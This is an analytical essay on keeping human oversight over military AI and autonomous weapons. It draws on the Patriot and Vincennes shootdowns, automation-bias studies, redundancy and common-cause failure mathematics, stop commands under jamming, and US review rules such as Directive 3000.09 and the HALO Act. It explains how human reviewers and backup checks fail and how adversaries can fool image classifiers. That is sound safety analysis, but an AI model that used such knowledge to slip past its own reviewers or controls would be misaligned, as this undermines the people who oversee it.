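On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and got no reply. The battery's crew believed that a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

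The British Ministry of Defence's investigation found several causes. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't easily check with anyone else. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

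Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the unit's commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

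The Tornado's crew died because people approved a wrong classification that they had little means of checking. In the second shootdown, people misunderstood what their order would make the system do. A safeguard added after the first shootdown did not prevent the second, because it depended on everyone remembering which mode the system was in.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended better identification equipment, better sharing of information about nearby aircraft, and more operator control over the Patriot's main actions. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, argued that crews also needed much more demanding training, because routine drills had taught them how to operate the system but not when to doubt it.

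### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, although the ship's Aegis system had tracked it correctly. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Aegis recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

The crew came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation traced part of this mistake to a military code that an operator had picked up, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Crew members then called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude was rising. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain, William Rogers, authorised the missiles that destroyed the airliner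 and killed everyone on board.

Aegis supplied data that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The large displays didn't show its altitude, so someone had to read successive numbers off a small screen and compare them in the middle of a battle. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this.

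A human had full authority over this decision, and no software chose the target or released the missiles. One officer had suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", a tendency to interpret new information as part of the attack the crew already expected. They recommended improving how the displays showed altitude, and the Navy began a long research programme on making decisions under stress.

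More scepticism towards the machine would have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but it could only have made matters worse on the *Vincennes*. People can also fire on the wrong people without an automated system. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising his Ranger platoon to fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was there, but the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos wants people to keep making lethal decisions, but thinks AI that pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

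### What improves performance

Training has the most evidence behind it, though little of it is direct. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and experienced radiologists followed it less often than novices. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among radiography students, compared with 4.8 among all participants. None of these studies randomly assigned people to training, and even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that the AI got wrong. Warnings alone help less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people using AI misclassified 35% of the misleading cases without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people working without AI. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the rates were 24% without it and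 15% with it.

**Displays that show uncertainty** can influence people, but the information has to be true. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). The researchers call this well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Explanations narrowed the gap in the Israeli study but did not help the doctors diagnosing blood diseases. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than working it out alone, but can otherwise increase it.

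**Disagreement prompts**, which alert a reviewer when sources conflict, would address the problem Ramos describes. The evidence for them comes mostly from accidents, not controlled tests, and people reportedly ignored software alerts before the Minab strike. A related method is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest it for lethal decisions. However, most of Holbrook's participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed, even though they had already committed to it. Deciding first probably works better when people also have something to check their answer against.

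Reviewers need **enough time**, but nobody has established how much. Participants in the nine-country experiment changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more heavily hidden pictures, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that Lavender operators had only seconds to review a target were probably wrong. A longer review also achieves little if the reviewer looks at the same data again. The Patriot crew, for example, needed both another minute and a working link to someone with a different view of the sky.

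The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, so studies using mammograms or aircraft silhouettes can't give a reliable error rate for a targeting office. Armed forces would have to measure their own, for example by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the staff catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

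## Backup checks, cut-offs and safe failure

Reviewers and supervisors will always miss some errors, so a safe design needs other ways to catch them or limit the damage. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a safety job in case one fails. For military AI, the backups are separate sensors, separate software, a second person, a separate way to stop the system, and a safe default (what the system does when everything else has failed).

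| Backup | Failure it covers | Where forces need it most |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor, such as radar alongside a camera | Smoke, jamming or a decoy misleads one sensor | Limited-control tier, on platforms that track targets by themselves |
| Separate software | One program has a coding or training error | Both tiers |
| Second person | One person makes a mistake, rushes or breaks the rules | The force decision, and the review of nominations in the advisory tier |
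| Separate way to stop | The main program freezes or ignores commands | Limited-control tier |
| Safe default | The link is down and the other backups have failed | Limited-control tier |

The advisory tier already has a safe default, because nothing happens if the officer doesn't approve the nomination. A drone in flight, however, has to do something, even if it only circles or lands.

Separate software might be a small program that only compares the drone's position with its boundary and blocks weapon release outside it. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than one that recognises targets. US F-16 fighters carry a comparable system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several pilots. But if the boundary program gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the autopilot, one false signal will defeat both.

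### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of wrong targets. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, both miss the same target 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Out of 1,000 wrong targets, one check alone would let about 50 through, while both together would let through two or three.

Real checks are rarely independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once, such as fog that blinds two cameras. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each check misses a share *q* of errors, and a share *b* of those misses have a cause that also defeats the other check, the chance that both miss is

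((1 − *b*)*q*)² + *bq*

With *q* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2, this gives 0.0016 + 0.01 = 0.0116, or about 1.2%. About 12 of the 1,000 wrong targets now get through, 10 of them because of the shared cause.

| Number of checks | Errors missed if checks are independent | Errors missed if 20% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

If the shared cause defeats all three checks, the third adds very little. Halving *b* to 0.1 while keeping two checks would cut the misses to 0.7%. Making two checks more different from each other is therefore usually better than adding a third of the same kind. However, *b* is hard to measure because it requires records of the rare cases in which both checks failed.

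Extra checks also block some attacks on valid targets. If each of two independent checks wrongly rejects 10% of valid targets, and either can block an attack, together they reject 19%. That may be acceptable for a planned strike, since staff can review the target again the next day. In missile defence, it would mean that nearly one in five incoming missiles gets no response.

### Why a reviewer needs other information

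An officer who sees only a system's label, score and cropped picture adds little as a second check, because a mistake by the system affects everything on the screen. In the formula, *b* is then close to 1. If *b* is 0.9, the system and the officer together miss 4.5% of errors, compared with 5% for the system alone. The opacity of many AI systems makes this worse, because operators may be unable to tell when the output is unreliable, as Just Security notes.

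Such a reviewer can still catch some errors by using knowledge that the system did not supply. An officer might notice that the coordinates are in the sea, or remember that a friendly unit moved into the area that morning. A more independent reviewer would examine the raw video before seeing the label, order a newer satellite image, or call someone who can see the target.

A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule is useful, but a non-AI source may not be independent. The outdated database record behind the Minab strike was a non-AI source, and checking a target nomination against it would only have confirmed the error. A stronger rule would require a source that the AI had not used and that is recent enough to show what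 is at the site now.

### Programs that fail together

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

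Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Although the students worked separately, they made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, so their programs' failures were not independent.

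Redundancy still helped. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong only about once in a million. Critics objected that professional programmers using stricter methods might share fewer errors. That is possible, but the experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without testing it.

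Training data is another weakness that image-recognition models share. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. A second model from another company would probably fail there too if it was trained on pictures of similar places. A separate backup for this kind of software needs different training data and preferably a different type of sensor.

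### Safeguards that cause accidents

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. He writes that extra parts can create new ways for everything to fail at once, that people may make less effort when they believe someone else is checking, and that organisations may take more risks because they feel protected.

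Safeguards can interfere with each other even when each works. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile at the battleship USS *Missouri*, which launched chaff (strips that reflect radar) to draw the missile away. A Phalanx gun in an automatic mode on a nearby frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. Testing each defence by itself would not have revealed the problem.

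Trust between checkers contributed to a much worse accident in April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman flew past and reported only that he saw two helicopters, which the lead pilot took as confirmation. The crew of a radar aircraft whose job included controlling that airspace did not intervene, and the electronic identification equipment failed to show that the helicopters were friendly. The wingman had heard the lead pilot's answer before he looked, and nobody had to state separately what the helicopters were.

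Extra risk-taking can cancel a safeguard's benefit even if no one makes worse decisions. If a second reviewer halves the share of wrong nominations that get through, but commanders respond by tripling the number of nominations, 50% more wrong targets get through than before.

Sagan's argument is a warning about how people use redundancy, and backups can still work. Airliners are very safe partly because they carry spare engines, sensors and flight computers. Unlike an engine, though, a reviewer may become less careful knowing that someone else is also checking. Armed forces can reduce this problem by giving each reviewer a particular question to answer and hiding the other reviewer's answer until both have finished.

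### The two-person rule

US nuclear forces require people to check each other. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs the crew of a second control centre to turn their keys.

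The rule makes sense because a single mistake or act of sabotage could be catastrophic and irreversible. It protects well against one officer who breaks the rules but poorly against a mistaken order, because both officers receive the same message and their job is to confirm that it is authentic, not to judge whether it is wise. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement.

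A similar rule could work for planned strikes that use AI. One officer could check the target file while another uses other sources to establish what is at the site now. If both officers look at the same screen, the second officer's approval adds little as a check. The rule also takes time, so it suits strikes on fixed buildings much better than defence against missiles that will arrive in seconds.

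### What the HALO Act would require

US Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would write several of these safeguards into law for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. The Senate's annual defence bill has a similar list, but *Arms Control Today* describes the prospects of that bill's rules as uncertain.

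The HALO Act requires each weapon to complete its engagements within a designated time and area and against a designated set of targets. Directive 3000.09 already limits time and area; the bill adds the limit on targets. The weapon may not widen these limits without explicit human authorisation. Before it uses force against a previously unauthorised target, a "designated commander" must carry out an independent review. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general far from the fighting, who may know less about the target than the officer on the spot and may take longer to reach.

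Under the bill, a weapon that can't keep to its limits must stop the engagement until people have evaluated the problem and recommended changes. This is stricter than the Directive, which lets the weapon continue if it gets more input from an operator. The bill also requires clear procedures for operators to terminate and disable all of the weapon's functions. However, it does not require the stop command to use separate hardware or a separate link, so one software fault could disable both the weapon's normal controls and the means of stopping it.

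The Directive calls for "transparent feedback on system status". The HALO Act would require this feedback in real or near-real time, and would also require it to cover the quality and sufficiency of the data the weapon relies on. An operator might then see that the target's position data is ten minutes old, or that one of two sensors has failed, instead of a single high confidence score.

The bill would require records of the data used to select a target, the system's "decision logic", what the operators did and which commander was accountable. The records must be detailed enough for investigators to judge afterwards whether everyone followed the rules. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would also keep a central collection of incidents and failures. Although records can't stop an attack, a force would use them to find out whether its safeguards keep failing for the same reason.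 A neural network's decision logic will be difficult to record. Engineers can save the inputs, the scores and the version of the model, but these may not explain why the model scored a lorry as a launcher.

The HALO Act revives the Department of Defense's 2012 rule for lost communications, which barred weapons from engaging targets that an operator had not already selected. The bill extends the rule beyond semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones and adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to what the weapon may not select for itself. The addition is probably meant to stop a jammed drone from searching for any tank to attack. But it could also imply that an operator may select "tanks" as a class before launch, which would let the drone attack any tank after losing its link. The bill would be clearer if it required the operator to have selected an individual target or a specific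 group.

The bill's design rules have wide exceptions. They do not apply to systems that defend only against incoming munitions, if there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. The same exception lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which presumably means defences against drones but could be read as exempting drones themselves. The bill also exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, so software that nominates targets for an officer would probably be exempt.

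These exceptions remove the record-keeping duty along with the limits on engagement. Removing the duty is hard to justify, because a defensive system that has seven seconds to fire can still save its data. Investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown relied on such recordings to find out where the crew had gone wrong. The exceptions do not apply to the bill's testing rules or its central collection of incidents, so some information about failures would still reach the Pentagon.

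### Stopping a weapon after launch

A stop command works only if it reaches the weapon. Designers can make a weapon continue unless it receives an order to stop, but then an enemy who jams the link prevents its operators from stopping it. They can instead make it continue only while it keeps receiving permission, but then the same jamming stops every such weapon in the area.

Encryption makes it difficult for an enemy to fake a command, but it does not prevent jamming. An enemy who breaks into the control network might also be able to send genuine commands. Despite some of these risks, American missiles on test flights carry a separate receiver so that safety officers can destroy one that goes off course. US nuclear missiles on operational duty carry no such device, and a common explanation is that an enemy might learn how to trigger it.

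Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 Directive for deleting a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official said that the word "control" had caused confusion. The Department of Defense still requires designs to take account of unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", and it also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. This limits the effect of the deletion.

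Another change in 2023 dropped the Directive's requirement that people be located with an automatic defence. Scharre explains that people on site could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. An enemy could not jam that backup, but an operator who controls a base's defensive weapon remotely over a network may have no way to stop it except through the link.

Operators also need time to stop an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough for an operator who has been watching the attack closely, but it is too short for someone who first has to work out what is happening. The delay achieves nothing when the link is down because, as the group points out, the human fail-safe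 is then absent.

### When stopping is the safe choice

The idea that a weapon should become harmless once its users lose control of it is more than a century old. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. It also bans torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target.

A loitering drone can follow the same principle by disarming its warhead and aborting if its link fails and it has no selected target in view.

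The military objection to aborting whenever the link is lost is that an enemy could defeat a whole force of drones with jammers. War on the Rocks, a US defence website, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. US policy also doesn't require a weapon to abort whenever there is doubt. Under the Directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives"; it does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable for weapons in general, but it leaves open what a weapon should do in the minute after it loses its link. A rule could let a drone finish its attack if a person has selected the target and the drone can still see it, and make it abort otherwise. This would keep some of the military benefit without letting jamming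 turn the drone into a weapon that chooses its own targets.

For a crewed ship under attack, holding fire can be more dangerous than firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. The gun might not have stopped both missiles, but on standby it gave the crew no protection.

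Whether a system should fire or hold fire by default depends on how likely the object is to be a threat and who dies if the system is wrong. Suppose a ship has 200 people on board, the approaching object is either a missile that would kill them all or an airliner carrying 300, and firing always destroys the object. If *p* is the chance that it is a missile, firing saves more lives on average when 200*p* is greater than 300(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 60%. If the object is either a missile or an empty drone, even a small chance of a missile justifies firing. The law raises the 60% threshold because airline passengers, unlike sailors in a war, are not lawful targets.

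After a fault, a ship's defences need a default between "off" and "fire at anything". They could keep engaging fast, low objects heading straight for the ship, but require a person's order to fire at anything that might be a piloted aircraft. The crew can also switch the system off by hand, without a radio link.

An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to protect, and nobody who can switch off its weapons by hand. If it loses its communications link and holds fire, the navy may lose an expensive ship, but a mistaken shot could kill the crew of an aircraft. Its weapons should therefore stop firing when the link is lost, unless the ship is also protecting people nearby.

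## How a system is placed in a tier and given more authority

Whether a ship's gun should fire or hold fire by default depends on who is aboard, what is approaching and whether anyone can intervene. Much the same facts help determine a system's tier.

The most important factors in placing a system are how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can reverse it. Software should also have less authority against people than against objects such as incoming missiles, because a person may surrender or turn out to be a civilian. Clutter matters because a town contains far more things that look like a target, or that a weapon must not hit, than the open sea does. Predictability matters too. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed if-then rules, are more predictable than models that learned from examples.

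Time and communications are harder to use than the other variables, because a short deadline or a lost link is a reason both for and against giving a system more authority. If a missile will arrive in 28 seconds, or jamming has cut the link, a person can do little, so there is a case for letting the software act, but nobody can correct it if it is wrong. These conditions should raise a system's authority only where the other variables are favourable, as when a ship far from any airliner shoots at incoming missiles. If a force simply added up scores for all six variables, an urgent deadline and a jammed link could outweigh the danger to civilians in a crowded market.

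The Australian officer writing for The Cove proposes a different grid, which sorts AI by the phase of targeting, the tempo of the operation and the AI's role. The role may be to support a decision, recommend a strike, or recommend a strike and carry it out. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, the grid has 45 cells. Each would have its own standard for the commander, which the officer leaves for the Australian forces to write. The grid doesn't account for what the target is, so a strike on an unoccupied radar and a strike on a house full of people could share a cell.

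### Schemes for sorting systems

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, published a way to classify automation that many later schemes resemble. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level. For choosing an action, the scale runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything without the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.

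An armed drone might score high on gathering information, analysing it and flying, but only level 5 on choosing a target. Designers then consider how these levels would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, how reliable the automation is, and what harm its errors would cause. The grid is good for showing where in a task a human decides but less useful for judging how well they decide, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name and one who spends a day both work at level 5.

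Military Standard 882E, the US system safety standard, puts software into one of five control categories and combines that category with the severity of the worst accident an error could cause. The result determines how rigorously engineers must check the software.

| Control category | What the software does | Rigour if an error could kill | Rigour if an error could cause only minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
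| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance to detect an error and intervene in time | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Level 2 | Level 4 |
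| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to prevent an accident | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information | None | None |

Level 4 requires tests aimed at safety. Level 3 requires more thorough tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Level 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and level 1 adds analysis of the code. Analysing the code is less useful for a neural network than for ordinary software, because most of the network's behaviour comes from learned numbers that engineers can't read as instructions.

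The standard requires rigour even for software that only gives advice. If a force counts a strike on the wrong building as an accident, software that nominates targets would fall into category 3 or 4 and need level 2 or 3 rigour.

Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 rules for dependable AI, covers office software as well as weapons. Project teams assess the risks, including ethical ones, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The Cove gives JSP 936's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The risk level determines who must approve a project, not how much authority the software gets, so someone senior enough could still give a high-risk system a great deal of authority.

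The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a "differentiated" approach that ties control more closely to the situation. They borrow a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from a human selecting the target and starting the attack to a program doing both with no human involvement. By default they would accept only the two strongest forms of control, in which a person picks the target either unaided or from a program's suggestions. States could agree on rules for exceptions based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. For example, a chance to veto might be enough against incoming missiles. The scheme matches the sorting variables better than the others, but it depends on agreement among states that have so far failed to agree on a treaty.

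The newest scheme covers AI agents, meaning language models that plan, query databases and use other software in many steps. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, divide permissions in the Brazilian forces by type of employment:

- In administrative work, an agent has the most freedom to search and combine non-sensitive records, but it may only write reports and analyses.
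- In strategic work, it may see high-level intelligence and produce scenarios, while generals and the defence ministry decide.
- In operational work, it may propose courses of action for the theatre commander to approve.
- In tactical work, it may read a platform's sensors live, but it may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

An agent near the weapons thus receives the most urgent data but has the least freedom to act on it. Any recommendation that could affect a weapon must pass through a "human-approval gate", so the whole design stays in the advisory tier however well an agent performs. The scheme is weak because it sorts agents by level of command instead of by how much harm they could do. A strategic agent that wrongly labels a whole class of buildings as military could do more damage than a tactical one that misclassifies a single radar return. Braga and colleagues describe a concept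 and have not built a prototype.

### One drone, two answers

For example, a drone's operator marks a lorry carrying a launcher as the target. Jamming cuts the link when the drone is 800 metres away, and software steers it the rest of the way.

On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the drone has the strongest form of human control, because a person selected the lorry and started the attack. Under Military Standard 882E, the steering software falls into category 1, the most autonomous, because it controls a live warhead and nothing can detect and stop a mistake after the link fails. Since a mistake could kill, the software needs level 1 rigour.

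Suppose a ship's gun picks its own targets while a crew watches, with time to stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rank it below the drone in human control because the crew can only veto its choices. The safety standard would place it in category 2, making it less autonomous than the drone. The two schemes rank the weapons in opposite orders because the first depends on who chose the target and the second on whether anything can stop an error, and a force needs to know both.

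The drone is semi-autonomous under the Directive, so it can skip senior review, but its software needs the most demanding safety checks. Engineers could add a separate program that disarms the warhead outside a set boundary. That might move the steering software to category 2, but the standard would still require level 1 rigour.

AI agents are even harder to classify. Just Security notes that Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which software would plan and carry out several steps itself, and that it is unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's categories. The article also warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A force should therefore classify a system by what it can do in tests as well as by its maker's stated purpose.

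### The Directive's senior review

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of review for new American weapons. A legal review, which US policy has required since 1974, assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Testing establishes what the weapon can do. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 checks whether it meets the policy on autonomy.

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon must pass the senior review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The rule also covers existing weapons converted into autonomous ones.

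The first review mostly examines designs and plans, including whether the weapon can stay within a set time and area and how the force will test it. The second examines results, and officials must verify that training and displays have been shown to support human judgment, that tests covered realistic enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The Department of Defense sets no maximum failure rate for either review. The Directive makes minimum thresholds for risk and reliability a research priority.

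Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people on them, against equipment in urgent or saturation attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

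The exemption for uncrewed vehicles may be the widest. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". His example is a robot dog that carries supplies and a gun to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, because tanks count as equipment even though they have crews.

Laboratory work and field experiments also fall outside the review, as the Pentagon's Michael Horowitz explained in 2023. But the Directive counts a prototype as fielded once forces put it into operational use, so a weapon labeled "experimental" should still need approval before it is sent to the front.

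In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Read literally, the Directive allows a waiver of the senior approvals and the list of things officials must verify, but not of its separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment. It sets no time limit for a waiver.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of a waiver within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. However, the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends a waiver, and a waiver from a previous year might not appear in the annual report. Basumallik and colleagues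 suggest requiring regular updates.

The public knows little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that by late 2023 officials would not comment on any particular weapon, though one said the process had started. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever blocked a weapon.

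### What evidence could justify promotion

Suppose the drone has performed well under an operator who approves each target, and a commander wants it to attack launchers in a set area without asking. The obvious evidence is a long run of trials without a wrong attack. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*.

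| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

At 20 live flights a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years. Simulation is much faster, but it tests the software only in a simulated world, which may lack things that would confuse the software in the real one.

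The acceptable rate of wrong attacks depends partly on how often forces will use the weapon and partly on how well people do the same job. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a campaign of 100,000 engagements would produce about ten wrong attacks. If crews hit the wrong target once in 100 attempts, 300 trials without an error would be reasonable evidence that the software is no worse. It is much easier to test whether software matches people than whether it is nearly perfect, but a force has to measure its crews under the same conditions first.

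The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials represent real use. Flights over an empty range don't test the situation that matters most, in which a civilian lorry is near the launcher. If only one flight in ten includes such a lorry, 30,000 flights test that situation 3,000 times, and the upper bound for it is 1 in 1,000.

**New software** weakens the result because the bound applies only to the version tested in flight. Wood and Hamilton note that testing can take longer than a company needs to build its next version, and that small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. A maker that updates its model monthly would release about 50 versions during those four years of flights. The Directive requires further tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work, and favours automated tools. Automation makes repeated testing practical,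 but old test cases can't show how the new version handles situations they don't cover.

Maven's image recognition has already worked poorly in new terrain. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When analysts tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it was little help until the developers added pictures taken there.

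An adapting enemy is the most serious problem, because difficult cases arise by chance in trials, while an enemy creates them on purpose. The same group cites research in which a few pieces of tape made software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose a drone makes one error in 10,000 in ordinary use, but the enemy learns a trick that fools it half the time and uses it in 1% of engagements. The overall error rate becomes 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.5%. That is roughly 50 times the tested rate, although the software has not changed. Specialists who try to fool the weapon before the enemy does can reduce this risk, but they can't put an upper limit on it, as random trials can for errors in ordinary use.

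Forces can collect other evidence more easily by running software in "shadow mode", in which people make every decision and the software only records what it would have done. Each disagreement shows an error by either the software or a person, provided somebody later finds out which was right. Braga and colleagues would also measure how often people override an agent, how long they take to approve its suggestions, and how often attackers manage to manipulate it. They would report results by task length too, since agents do worse on long chains of steps. If the override rate falls from 10% to 1%, the software may have improved, or its reviewers may have stopped checking its suggestions.

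No single test result would justify moving from human approval of each target to human approval of a whole area. It would be more defensible to give the system more authority for one function, one type of target and one region, and keep the old level of control everywhere else. To get some of the evidence earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require makers to document each system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract.

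### Who does the testing

In the United States, the services test their own weapons, while the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees the tests of major programmes. Congress created the director's post in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Under the Directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for the data that forces collect after fielding. It also directs extra testing when new software gives a weapon a new way of operating. Promoting a system to a tier with more authority would depend on these tests and data.

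In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut by citing a review that found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, the changes reduced the office's ability to oversee testing.

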